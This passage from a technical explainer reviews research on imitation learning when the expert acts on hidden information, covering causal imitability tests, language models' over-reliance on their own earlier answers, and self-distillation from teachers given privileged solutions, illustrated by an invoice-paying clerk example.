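This works because the same history means different things depending on who produced it. Consider the history "pulled arm 3, got nothing". In recordings of the expert, arm 3 is the best arm in 33% of the cases with this history, and the expert pulls it again in about 27% of them. When the agent made the first pull at random, arm 3 is the best in only 7.7% of the cases, and the expert names it in about 14%. An agent that trains on its own histories learns the second set of frequencies. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result, which is that for each history the loss is smallest when

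$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = P_E\big(a \mid do(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1}),\; o_1,\ldots,o_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $P_E$ is the probability that the expert would choose $a$ next, given the results $o_1,\ldots,o_{t-1}$ of the agent's own earlier actions.

The procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger was designed to protect a learner from unfamiliar situations, and a learner that could predict the expert perfectly would hardly need that protection. When the expert has hidden information, the bias remains no matter how good the model is or how much data it has.

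Recordings alone can't teach the agent this way. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the agent opens box 2 during training. The recording doesn't show what happens after that choice. A developer could find another recording in which the expert opened box 2, but there the prize was in box 2, so using its continuation would teach the agent that its guess was right. Even a collection containing every possible sequence of actions and results wouldn't help, because each sequence comes with the contexts that led the expert to produce it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the developer has to add assumptions about what the expert might have known. In 2021, they considered building such assumptions into the training of a sequence model an open problem.

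A company with 1,000 recordings of the clerk is in this position. It could show the clerk the agent's half-finished batches and ask what should happen next, but only while the clerk still remembers or can find out what the manager said about each batch.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a way to partly avoid needing an informed expert. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on games in which experts opened a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Part of the code was the same in every game and the rest was random. The experts always knew the whole code, so the model learned to treat any flipped switch as correct and predicted that its own guesses would open the lock.

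Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had opened. This reduced a measure of the gap between the model's expectation of success and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of codes it got right hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training corrected the model's confidence, but the model still had no way to learn the random part of the code. Better confidence is still useful because an agent that knows it is guessing could stop and ask. The method also needs a reliable signal of failure, such as the padlock staying shut. Other tasks may not provide one, since a wrongly paid invoice can look exactly like a properly paid one.

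### Language models and their own earlier answers

Ortega and colleagues expected language models to have the same fault, because people who write text know things that the text leaves out. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if it had been written by someone who knew who the author was.

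Most experiments since then have tested the narrower question of how much weight a model gives its own earlier output. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a text version of the bandit with ten buttons, using made-up histories in which one button had been pressed up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequently pressed button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it had a different weakness, a tendency to settle for the best button it had tried so far.

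Schmied and colleagues link the smaller model's habit to the copycat problem in behaviour cloning and suspect that the habit comes from training on text. On-policy reinforcement learning reduced it. For histories with up to ten repetitions, the model's share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but the habit remained strong in histories with many repetitions.

They also trained the small model to imitate UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that tends to pick arms that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried. The clone did about as well as UCB itself, with no sign that off-policy training had ruined it. This fits the theory. UCB chooses its arm from the visible history alone, so cloning it is safe because its actions can't reveal any hidden knowledge.

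Newer models appear to handle simple bandits better. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Google's Gemini explored quickly and mostly followed the rewards, although the options' names could still sway its choices.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had a model choose between two latitudes for a city, read advice that supposedly came from another model, and then choose again. The model could see its first answer in only some of the trials. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the switching was random variation between attempts, but seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even though the answer contained only what the model had already produced. Unlike the bandit agent, which gave too little weight to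 signs that it was wrong, these models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

A model's past mistakes can also lead to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then put errors into the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. The models had all the information they needed for the sum. One explanation in the spirit of Ortega and colleagues is that the hidden fact is how reliable whoever wrote the earlier answers was, so a history full of errors makes further errors seem likely.

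Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that earlier turns influenced them less because their old reasoning was no longer in their context. Current computer-use agents usually reason before acting and are trained with reinforcement learning, so they are probably less prone to latching than an agent trained only to imitate the clerk.

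Agents trained mainly by imitation do get stuck, however. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs and found that the student models often fell into loops, typically reading a file piece by piece until time ran out. In their method, the student starts a task and a stronger model takes over partway through. The student then trains only on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised the success rate over ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a small student and 13% for a larger one. The stronger model had no information that the student lacked, so the experiment shows the value of training on the student's own histories but doesn't test the effect of hidden context.

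*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) comes closer to counterfactual teaching. An expert model criticised the student's own attempts, with access to the reference solution and the user's situation, which the student never saw. When the researchers withheld this information from the expert, the student's success rate after training fell by 7.5% on average. The expert's extra information therefore helped the student, provided that the expert commented on what the student had done.

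The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on agents that work through a screen. It tests for repetitive action loops, and reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on those tests from 72.9% to 82.4%. The theory predicts an improvement from on-policy training, but an agent may also keep clicking the same button because it has misread the screen or the page is slow to respond. The score doesn't separate those cases from latching.

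## Highway driving: when no quantity of recordings is enough

An agent that trains on its own histories can stop treating its guesses as evidence, but it still needs some sign of what the demonstrator knew. If it never gets one, more recordings won't help. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how to recognise such cases before training, using a diagram of which variables influence which.

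In their example, a developer wants to use drone footage of highways to teach a car when to accelerate. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights, which the drivers could see and reacted to.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this to a toy model in which every variable is 0 or 1. The right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light ahead, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic. The driver sees both and always acts correctly. In the footage, which shows only the traffic, the driver seems to choose each action half the time whatever the traffic. A clone therefore chooses at random and succeeds half the time, and no other policy based on the traffic alone does better. The clone already matches the driver's frequencies perfectly, so more footage would leave its success rate at 50%.

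### Testing a diagram

A causal diagram, with its arrows from causes to effects, here includes the outcome $Y$, a measure of how well things went, which the recordings needn't contain. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy $\pi$ for which

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every world that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of outcomes when the learner acts, and the right side is the distribution when the expert does. The definition covers every such world because the diagram shows which arrows exist but not how strong the influences are.

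Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining link between action and outcome comes from shared causes, not from what the action does.
2. List the variables that the learner can see before it acts.
3. Look for a set of these variables that blocks every remaining path between action and outcome.

A variable in the set blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause on that path. But if two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, the path is already blocked, and adding that variable to the set opens it.

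If a set $Z$ passes, the outcomes in the recordings satisfy

$$P(y) = \sum_{x,z} P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid do(x), z)$$

A learner that copies $P(x \mid z)$ leaves every term unchanged, so it does as well as the expert. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no set passes, no method can guarantee that a learner will match the expert when given only the diagram and recordings of this kind.

The tail-light diagram fails because the light influences both the driver's action and the outcome, and no variable the learner observes blocks the path between them through the light.

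Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a driving example that passes the test. A driver reacts to car horns, but the recordings have no sound. The outcome depends on where the other cars are, not on the horns. A learner with front, rear and side cameras can see all those cars, and their positions block every path, so it can match the driver without hearing anything. Without the side camera, the test fails, and in their toy version the success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

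### When an extra input does harm

A learner can do worse when it is given everything in the recordings. In the diagram for Zhang and colleagues' highway experiment, the hidden tail light affects the driver but not the outcome. The footage shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car reacts to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. Using the left-hand car as an input therefore opens a path between the driver's action and the outcome, through the light and the weather. The speed of the car in front passes the test on its own.

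The driver's actions had nothing to do with the weather. A clone that uses the left-hand car's behavior as an input reacts to the weather indirectly, because that car's braking partly reflects the weather.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far the learner's distribution of outcomes was from the expert's, where zero means they are identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the left-hand car. In the simpler model behind the experiment, the extra input lowered the success rate from 47% to 29%. The cars' speeds came from real recordings, but the researchers constructed the light, the weather, the left-hand car's braking and the outcome, after searching for a model in which the extra input did harm. The experiment confirms that an extra input can do harm, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens on real roads.

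### The clerk's diagram

In the clerk's office, the manager's decision determines both what the clerk clicks and whether paying is right, so the diagram is

$$\text{click} \leftarrow \text{manager's decision} \rightarrow \text{outcome} \qquad\qquad \text{click} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

After we delete the arrow from the click to the outcome, a path still connects them through the manager's decision. Nothing on the screen blocks that path, so the test fails.

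Suppose the accounting system logs every decision correctly in an approval field before the clerk clicks. The agent can then see the decision, which blocks the path. Cloning gives the right policy, which is to pay after an approval and hold after a refusal.

A field with errors is a harder case. Suppose it is as reliable as the assistant's original green labels, which matched the manager's decision on 940 of 1,000 invoices. Whether the test passes depends on what the clerk was using:

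| Approval field | What the clerk acts on | Test | Clerk's wrong decisions | Agent's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Phone call | Fails | 0 | 200 |
| Always correct | Phone call | Passes | 0 | 0 |
| Has errors | Phone call | Fails | 0 | 60 |
| Has errors | The field | Passes | 60 | 60 |

The agent makes the same 60 mistakes in the last two rows. In the last row the clerk makes them too, so the agent performs as well as the clerk. Passing the test guarantees only that the agent will do as well as the person it copies.

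The timing of the field also matters. If the system fills it in after payment, the agent can't use it to decide whether to pay.

### Matching the results instead of the actions

Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes succeed when the test fails. This requires a measured intermediate result $S$ that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. The learner can then look for a policy that produces the same distribution of $S$ as the expert. With two possible actions, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and a result $s_1$ that either occurs or doesn't, the policy is

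$$\pi(x_1) = \frac{P(s_1) - P(s_1 \mid do(x_0))}{P(s_1 \mid do(x_1)) - P(s_1 \mid do(x_0))}$$

The learner needs to know what each action would cause, even though something hidden influenced the expert's choices. One way to find out is to measure a further step $W$ between the action and $S$ that the hidden factor doesn't touch directly. The recordings then show how the action changes $W$ and how $W$ changes $S$, and the front-door formula combines the two:

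$$P(s \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(w \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(s \mid x', w)\,P(x')$$

In one experiment, the expert chose $x_1$ 82% of the time, and a bad result followed in about 24% of cases. Under the experiment's probabilities, a learner would get a bad result about 24% of the time if it always chose $x_1$ and about 76% if it always chose $x_0$, so the formula gives $\pi(x_1) = 1$. Always choosing $x_1$ does as well as the expert, but a learner that chooses $x_1$ 82% of the time, as the expert did, gets a bad result about a third of the time.

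To make the problem harder, Zhang and colleagues replaced $W$ with pictures of handwritten digits. Their method still came closer than cloning to the expert's distribution of outcomes, with a distance of 0.0634 compared with 0.1900. They discarded three of the 16 runs because training had collapsed.

The formula sometimes gives a number below 0 or above 1, which can't be a probability, so not every model has a solution. Among randomly generated models with this structure, about half did.

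The clerk's office is one of the cases without a solution, because no policy that ignores the manager's decision can match the clerk's record. If the office logged a complaint about every wrong decision, the clerk would cause none, while any such policy would cause at least 200 per 1,000 invoices.

### Several decisions in a row

Most computer tasks involve a series of actions, and testing each one separately can give the wrong answer. Kumor and colleagues work backwards from the last action. They test it, replace the expert's way of choosing it with the learner's, and then use the altered diagram to test the action before it. They prove that this procedure finds a suitable set of inputs for each action whenever one exists.

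It can also show that a later action makes an earlier mistake harmless. Suppose the clerk phones the manager in the morning and schedules the approved invoices. The system logs the manager's decisions at noon, and in the afternoon the clerk releases the payments she scheduled. Only the release affects the outcome, and at that point she could release or hold any invoice.

An agent that copies the clerk's visible habit will release the payments it scheduled itself, and it chose those by guessing. If it uses the noon log instead, it will release the right payments even if its morning guesses were wrong. The recordings support either policy because the clerk's schedule always agreed with the log, but the test selects the policy that uses the log.

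Kumor and colleagues tested this kind of diagram on 10,000 random models. The average gap between learner and expert was 0.04% when the learner used the inputs their method chose, about what sampling error would produce, and 0.27% when it used whichever of the expert's inputs it could see. In a diagram where no inputs pass, clones differed from the expert by only 0.19% on average.

A failed test rules out a guarantee, but as these tiny gaps show, it doesn't predict how much a clone will lose. The loss can be negligible when the hidden variable has little influence, or as large as in the toy highway. The clerk's case is closer to the toy highway, because the phone call alone determines whether payment is right.

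*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tried the approach on much longer tasks, applying the test to a short sliding window of recent steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind that also disturbs its compass. Learners that used every input, including the compass, almost never reached the goal. A clone without the compass achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but 71% in a large one, where small errors had more time to build up. Two new methods, in which the learner also practises in the simulator, averaged 90% across all the tasks. The strict test failed because the learner couldn't see which way the robot was facing, but the learner could still come close to the expert using the remaining inputs.

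### Rules that apply only in some situations

A hidden variable may matter only some of the time. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give the example of driving recordings that leave out the speed limit. The driver's speed depends on the limit on an open road, but in heavy traffic it depends only on the other cars, so a learner that can see the traffic can match the driver there.

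They mark such an arrow with the situation in which it disappears, then test a separate diagram for each situation. If the situation is influenced only by other situational variables, the expert's performance can be imitated if and only if every diagram passes. Without that condition, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also combined the idea with measured intermediate results in a small artificial model, where their learner earned an average reward of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the expert and about 1.19 for two simpler imitators.

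In the clerk's office, for example, invoices under \$100 might need no approval. An agent could then pay those safely and pass the rest to a person. But someone has to tell the developer about the rule, because the recordings would look the same if those invoices did need approval and had all received it.

### Disturbances that the expert didn't see either

In the examples so far, the expert knew the hidden fact and used it. Recordings can also contain disturbances that the expert didn't know about. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat these separately because a learner should recover what the expert knew but ignore the disturbances.

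Their example is airline pricing. The experts know about seasonal demand, which the data leaves out. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the profit margin. If $s_t$ is the visible state, $u_t^o$ what only the expert sees and $u_t^\varepsilon$ the disturbance, the recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon$$

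When costs rise, the experts raise the price and the visible profit falls. A clone therefore learns to charge more when profit is low, even if the experts never intended that.

Shao and colleagues remove this bias using the older part of the trace. They assume that disturbances $k$ steps apart are independent. The history up to step $t-k$ then carries no information about the present disturbance but still helps predict the present state. If $\pi_h$ is the best guess at the expert's intended action from the full history, it satisfies

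$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the next $k$ steps from the older history. It then trains a policy to predict actions from these generated histories, which breaks the link between the disturbance and the visible state. The full history remains useful for inferring what the expert knew.

They tested it on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, scoring the undisturbed expert as 1 and random actions as 0. DML-IL did best on all four tasks, while ordinary clones, with or without a history, learned almost nothing useful. When disturbances lasted ten steps, it scored 0.62 on pricing and 0.72 on HalfCheetah, one of the robots. But DML-IL has to be given $k$, or a safe upper limit. Setting $k$ to five instead of ten lowered the scores to 0.32 and 0.35, and developers generally can't use the data to check whether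 a value is right. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) raises the related problem that past states may be unsuitable for this purpose when a disturbance spans several steps.

As in Swamy and colleagues' tests, only the expert knew the robots' target speed. Shao and colleagues rescaled the recorded positions by that speed so that a learner could infer it from the history. Their error bound shows why this mattered. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

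$$T^2\left(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning error, $\nu$ is larger when the older history is a poorer guide to the present, and $c$ depends on the disturbance. The last term, $\delta$, again stands for what the history does not show. More recordings can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$, which stays large in the example of the clerk's phone calls.

The office equivalent of a disturbance might be a slow remote connection that shifts a list just as the clerk clicks, so that she opens the wrong invoice. An agent should learn from her phone calls and ignore the shifting list. DML-IL would be hard to apply here because it assumes the disturbance is added to the action. A disturbance can be added to a price, but there is no obvious way to add one to a choice between Pay and Hold.

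### Drawing the diagram for a real office

All the graphical tests depend on having the right diagram, and nobody has a reliable one for office work. Kumor and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to supply it. Inferring it from recordings is difficult even in simpler settings. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods often narrow the possibilities only to a group of diagrams that fit the data equally well. Some methods also assume that there are no hidden common causes, which is the assumption in doubt here. With screenshots, someone also has to decide what counts as a variable before any diagram can be inferred.

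This is a strong objection to using the test to certify a finished agent, but it is less damaging to using the test to decide what to record, which requires only a small part of the diagram. For each important decision, a company can ask its staff whether anything off screen would have made them click differently, and whether the same thing affects which click is right. If both answers are yes, the company needs to record that fact before the click. The manager's decision clearly meets both conditions. A clerk's habit of clearing small invoices before lunch affects her clicks, but the company doesn't need to record it if the order of payment doesn't matter.

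Staff may forget or be unaware of an influence, so the diagram could still lack an arrow. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow, because an unnecessary one can only make the test harder to pass, perhaps requiring one more field on a form. A missing arrow could lead the company to approve an agent that pays refused invoices.

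## Language models taught by a teacher who has seen the answer

Researchers who train language models choose what each copy of a model receives, so they can do something close to erasing what the clerk knows and recording her again, which nobody can do with a person. They give one copy, the teacher, a maths problem with its worked solution. They give a second copy, the student, only the problem and train it to behave like the teacher. The solution is privileged information, meaning that the teacher has it during training but the student won't have it in use.

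Researchers call this method on-policy self-distillation. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe one round of training:

1. The student answers the problem one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The teacher writes nothing. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the problem, the solution and what the student has written so far.
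3. Training compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student to bring them closer. In the original version, the teacher stays fixed.

If $x$ is the problem, $r$ the solution and $y$ the student's answer of $L$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

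Here $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. This is called the forward KL because the teacher comes first. Developers often cap how much any one token can add to the loss.

The method gives the student a training signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on maths problems usually gives one reward for the whole answer. The student also trains on answers it wrote itself, which should keep it from sticking to its own guesses.

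### The average of many informed teachers

A student that can't see the solution can't fully match a teacher whose choices depend on it. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the best possible student does instead. Let $z$ be everything the student can see and $R$ the hidden information. Under the forward KL, the best student is

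$$p^*(a \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(a \mid z, R)\big]$$

This is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the possible values of the hidden information. The remaining loss is $I(A; R \mid z)$, the information that the teacher's choice $A$ carries about $R$ beyond what the student can see. Further training of the student cannot reduce it. The proof applies to the uncapped loss.

The clerk's clone averaged in the same way. Even if a teacher saw the manager's decision on every invoice and always picked the right button, the best student without access to those decisions would still give Pay a probability of 80% on every invoice, as the clone did.

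Some versions of the method use the reverse KL, which puts the student first in the divergence. Robert and Qader explain that this pushes a student to settle on one of the teacher's behaviours instead of covering them all. If the teacher assigns the right button a probability of 99%, the forward KL leads to a student that assigns Pay 79.4%. The reverse KL averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities and leads to about 94%. The second student is much more confident, although neither has any information about the manager's decision.

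Hossain and colleagues point out that the solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a capable enough student could work it out. The invoice example is different because the manager's decision doesn't follow from anything on the invoice.

### What the solution does to doubt

A model that has the solution also writes differently. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, chose 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could solve only some of the time. They varied what the model received and counted ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check":

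| What the model received besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its private reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model was given the full solution, its responses shrank to a seventh of their length, and the uncertainty words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5. It is reasonable for a model that already has the answer to respond this way, but its responses are a poor example for a model that doesn't.

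Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses written without the solution and, separately, on 800 correct responses written with it. They tested the results on four sets of maths problems that the training data didn't include:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| After training on responses written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
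| After training on responses written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The AIME tests have only 30 questions each, so a difference of a few points can be due to chance, but a fall from 54.79 to 20.21 is far too large for that. Every response in both training sets was correct, so a developer who checked only the answers would have had no reason to reject the harmful set.

The harmful responses were also about a sixth as long as the others, so the model might simply have learned to stop too early. To test whether losing the expressions of doubt itself lowered scores, Kim and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, without an informed teacher, and penalised the ten uncertainty words even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation, perhaps because the model could still express doubt in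 other words.

This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of the checking that usually follows them, since a model that never writes "wait" will probably recheck its work less often.

Training on the student's own answers didn't prevent the harm. When the teacher had the full solution, the student's AIME24 score fell by about 40% and its AMC23 score by about 15%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised both slightly. These tests used the reverse KL, so the averaging result for the forward KL doesn't directly apply. Removing the private reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the drop. Updating the teacher along with the student increased it, because the student's growing confidence then helped make the teacher more confident too.

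### Why chemistry and customer service went better

In chemistry, the same kind of self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and maths to the variety of the tasks. The chemistry collection has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same collection. The maths training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests include types the model hasn't practised.

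They checked this explanation by training on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tests, the students trained on the fewest problems lost the most. Doubt therefore seems mostly unnecessary on familiar tasks and useful on new ones. But the experiment varied only the number of maths problems, so other differences between chemistry and maths may matter too.

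Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, report gains on longer tasks, in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated shopper or plan a trip. They wanted a small model to learn from a stronger one without access to the stronger model's reasoning, so they gave the teacher information from the stronger model's successful runs. Depending on the experiment, this was the full list of tool calls, only the tool names, or a short hint summarising the run.

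Their main method, π-Distill, trains both roles in one shared model. The overall objective, which training tries to raise, is

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}$$

The teacher's part of the training objective rewards completing the task but subtracts a penalty when the teacher moves too far from what the student would do. The student's part trains the student on the teacher's runs, with more weight on the successful ones. The setting $\alpha$ controls the weight of each part. The method beat the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that sequence included the stronger model's full reasoning. The student also improved on tool tasks it was not trained on.

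These agents can look things up, which probably explains much of the contrast with maths. If the teacher's list contains a call that fetches a customer's details, the student can ask the customer for their name and make the same call, whereas a student solving a maths problem alone has nobody to ask. The penalty also discourages the teacher from relying on steps that would make no sense to the student.

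The form of the privileged information would therefore matter a lot for the clerk's agent. If the teacher has only the manager's decision, it has no reason to phone the manager, so it would never show the student how to find out what the decision is. It could show this if it instead had a list of actions beginning with the phone call.

### Most help where the student can least use it

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the solution helps at different points. They cut off a student's answers partway through and let the model continue, with or without the solution. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model:

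| Original answer | Student alone | Teacher with the solution | Teacher with an unrelated solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended wrong or unfinished | 37% | 77% | 32% |
| Ended correctly | 95% | 99% | 91% |

The teacher's advantage came almost entirely from answers that had gone wrong, where it depended on information the student didn't have. Those answers also took up most of the training, since about 70% of the student's attempts never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Self-distillation helped larger models less. Its average gain on three maths competitions was 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.14 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

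The proposed fix, OASIS, collects eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher usually receives another of the student's attempts, often a failed one, instead of the solution. The gains were 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes. The smallest model had to generate about 16 times as much text, and most of the results come from single training runs. Still, the method did better with nearly all of the teacher's special knowledge removed.

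Other evidence suggests that the solution contributes less than the method's design implies. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports that giving a 4-billion-parameter teacher the solution raised its success on very hard problems from 1% to 64%. But when teachers of three sizes were given the solution and asked whether partial answers contained mistakes, they identified at most about a quarter of the faulty ones.

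They then trained students with the model's "thinking" mode off, using teachers with it on. After 100 training steps, students whose teachers had no solution scored higher than students whose teachers had one, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be chance. Most of the benefit apparently came from the teacher's thinking mode. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that giving the teacher a solution to a different problem could produce a better student than giving it the correct solution. A student's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything from the hidden information.

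### A perfect teacher with nothing to pass on

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds but the student learns nothing. The task is to write ten digits that are either all 0s or all 1s. The student picks each digit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

The teacher sees the student's completed string, including the last digit. When the teacher writes its own string, it repeats that digit ten times and always succeeds. But during training, it advises the student at each position before the student reaches the last digit. Whatever the student has written so far, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's advice averages out to tossing a fair coin, which the student already does.

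The student could have succeeded without the hidden digit by writing 0 every time. The teacher's advice couldn't teach it to do this, because half the time the advice was to write 1. In the clerk's case, by contrast, no policy based on the screen alone can be right every time.

Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which some of the teacher's skill does transfer. Let $Q(z,a)$ be the student's chance of eventual success if it takes action $a$ now and then continues as usual. If $p$ is the student's current policy and $\bar q$ the teacher's average advice, the advice helps when

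$$\sum_a \big(\bar q(a \mid z) - p(a \mid z)\big)\,Q(z,a) > 0$$

Suppose an untrained agent pays half of all invoices at random, while the informed teacher pays 80% on average. Pay is the right decision 80% of the time and Hold 20%, so the sum is $0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Matching the teacher's average therefore raises the agent's share of correct decisions from 50% to 68%. The agent has learned that most invoices are payable but still can't distinguish them from the rest. It would do better to pay every invoice, which would be right 80% of the time.

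Their own method gives the teacher the student's complete attempt as well as the solution. If the attempt succeeded, training keeps the teacher close to what the student did. If it failed, the teacher learns to find a successful continuation that isn't too different from the student's usual behaviour. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on three maths competitions from 38.6 to 48.4, compared with 42.8 for ordinary self-distillation. Using only the attempt or only the extra training gained less than a point over ordinary self-distillation. In a single run with a larger model, the full method gained only 0.8 points.

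### Changing what the teacher passes on

Student models sometimes pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only a question during a test wrote about "the given solution". Purified OPSD, a method described in *Steering the Teacher* (2026), tries to remove this kind of influence. It takes the teacher's log probabilities and subtracts those of a copy that sees the solution but not the question. This reduces the influence of predictions that come from reading the solution alone.

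Qiu and Agarwal tested purified self-distillation with teacher and student both in thinking mode. After 100 training steps, it had raised the students' scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while ordinary self-distillation had lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The teacher differed from the student only in having the solution, so the gain did depend on the solution. *Steering the Teacher* instead adjusts the teacher's internal activity during training so that the teacher refers to the solution less and keeps reconsidering its steps.

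Another approach is to give the teacher criteria instead of an answer. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) trained models on health questions, using physician-written lists of what a good response should and shouldn't do. For a question about ear pain, the criteria included explaining the possible causes and not recommending ear drops without first asking what kind they were.

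On HealthBench, a test that scores answers against lists of criteria, a 7-billion-parameter model started with a score of 0.169. Teachers that saw a model answer raised the score to 0.172 at best, and teachers that saw the criteria raised it to 0.215. Using the criteria only to calculate a reward raised it to 0.193. Bablani and colleagues argue that a model answer pulls the student towards one of many good responses, while the criteria describe what those responses have in common. They trained each version only once, but found similar results with two other models.

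In the clerk's case, knowing that the manager approved a particular invoice helps the teacher with that decision but doesn't help the student with the next one. The student can learn to get the manager's approval before paying, because that rule applies to every invoice, provided that the student has some way to ask for approval.

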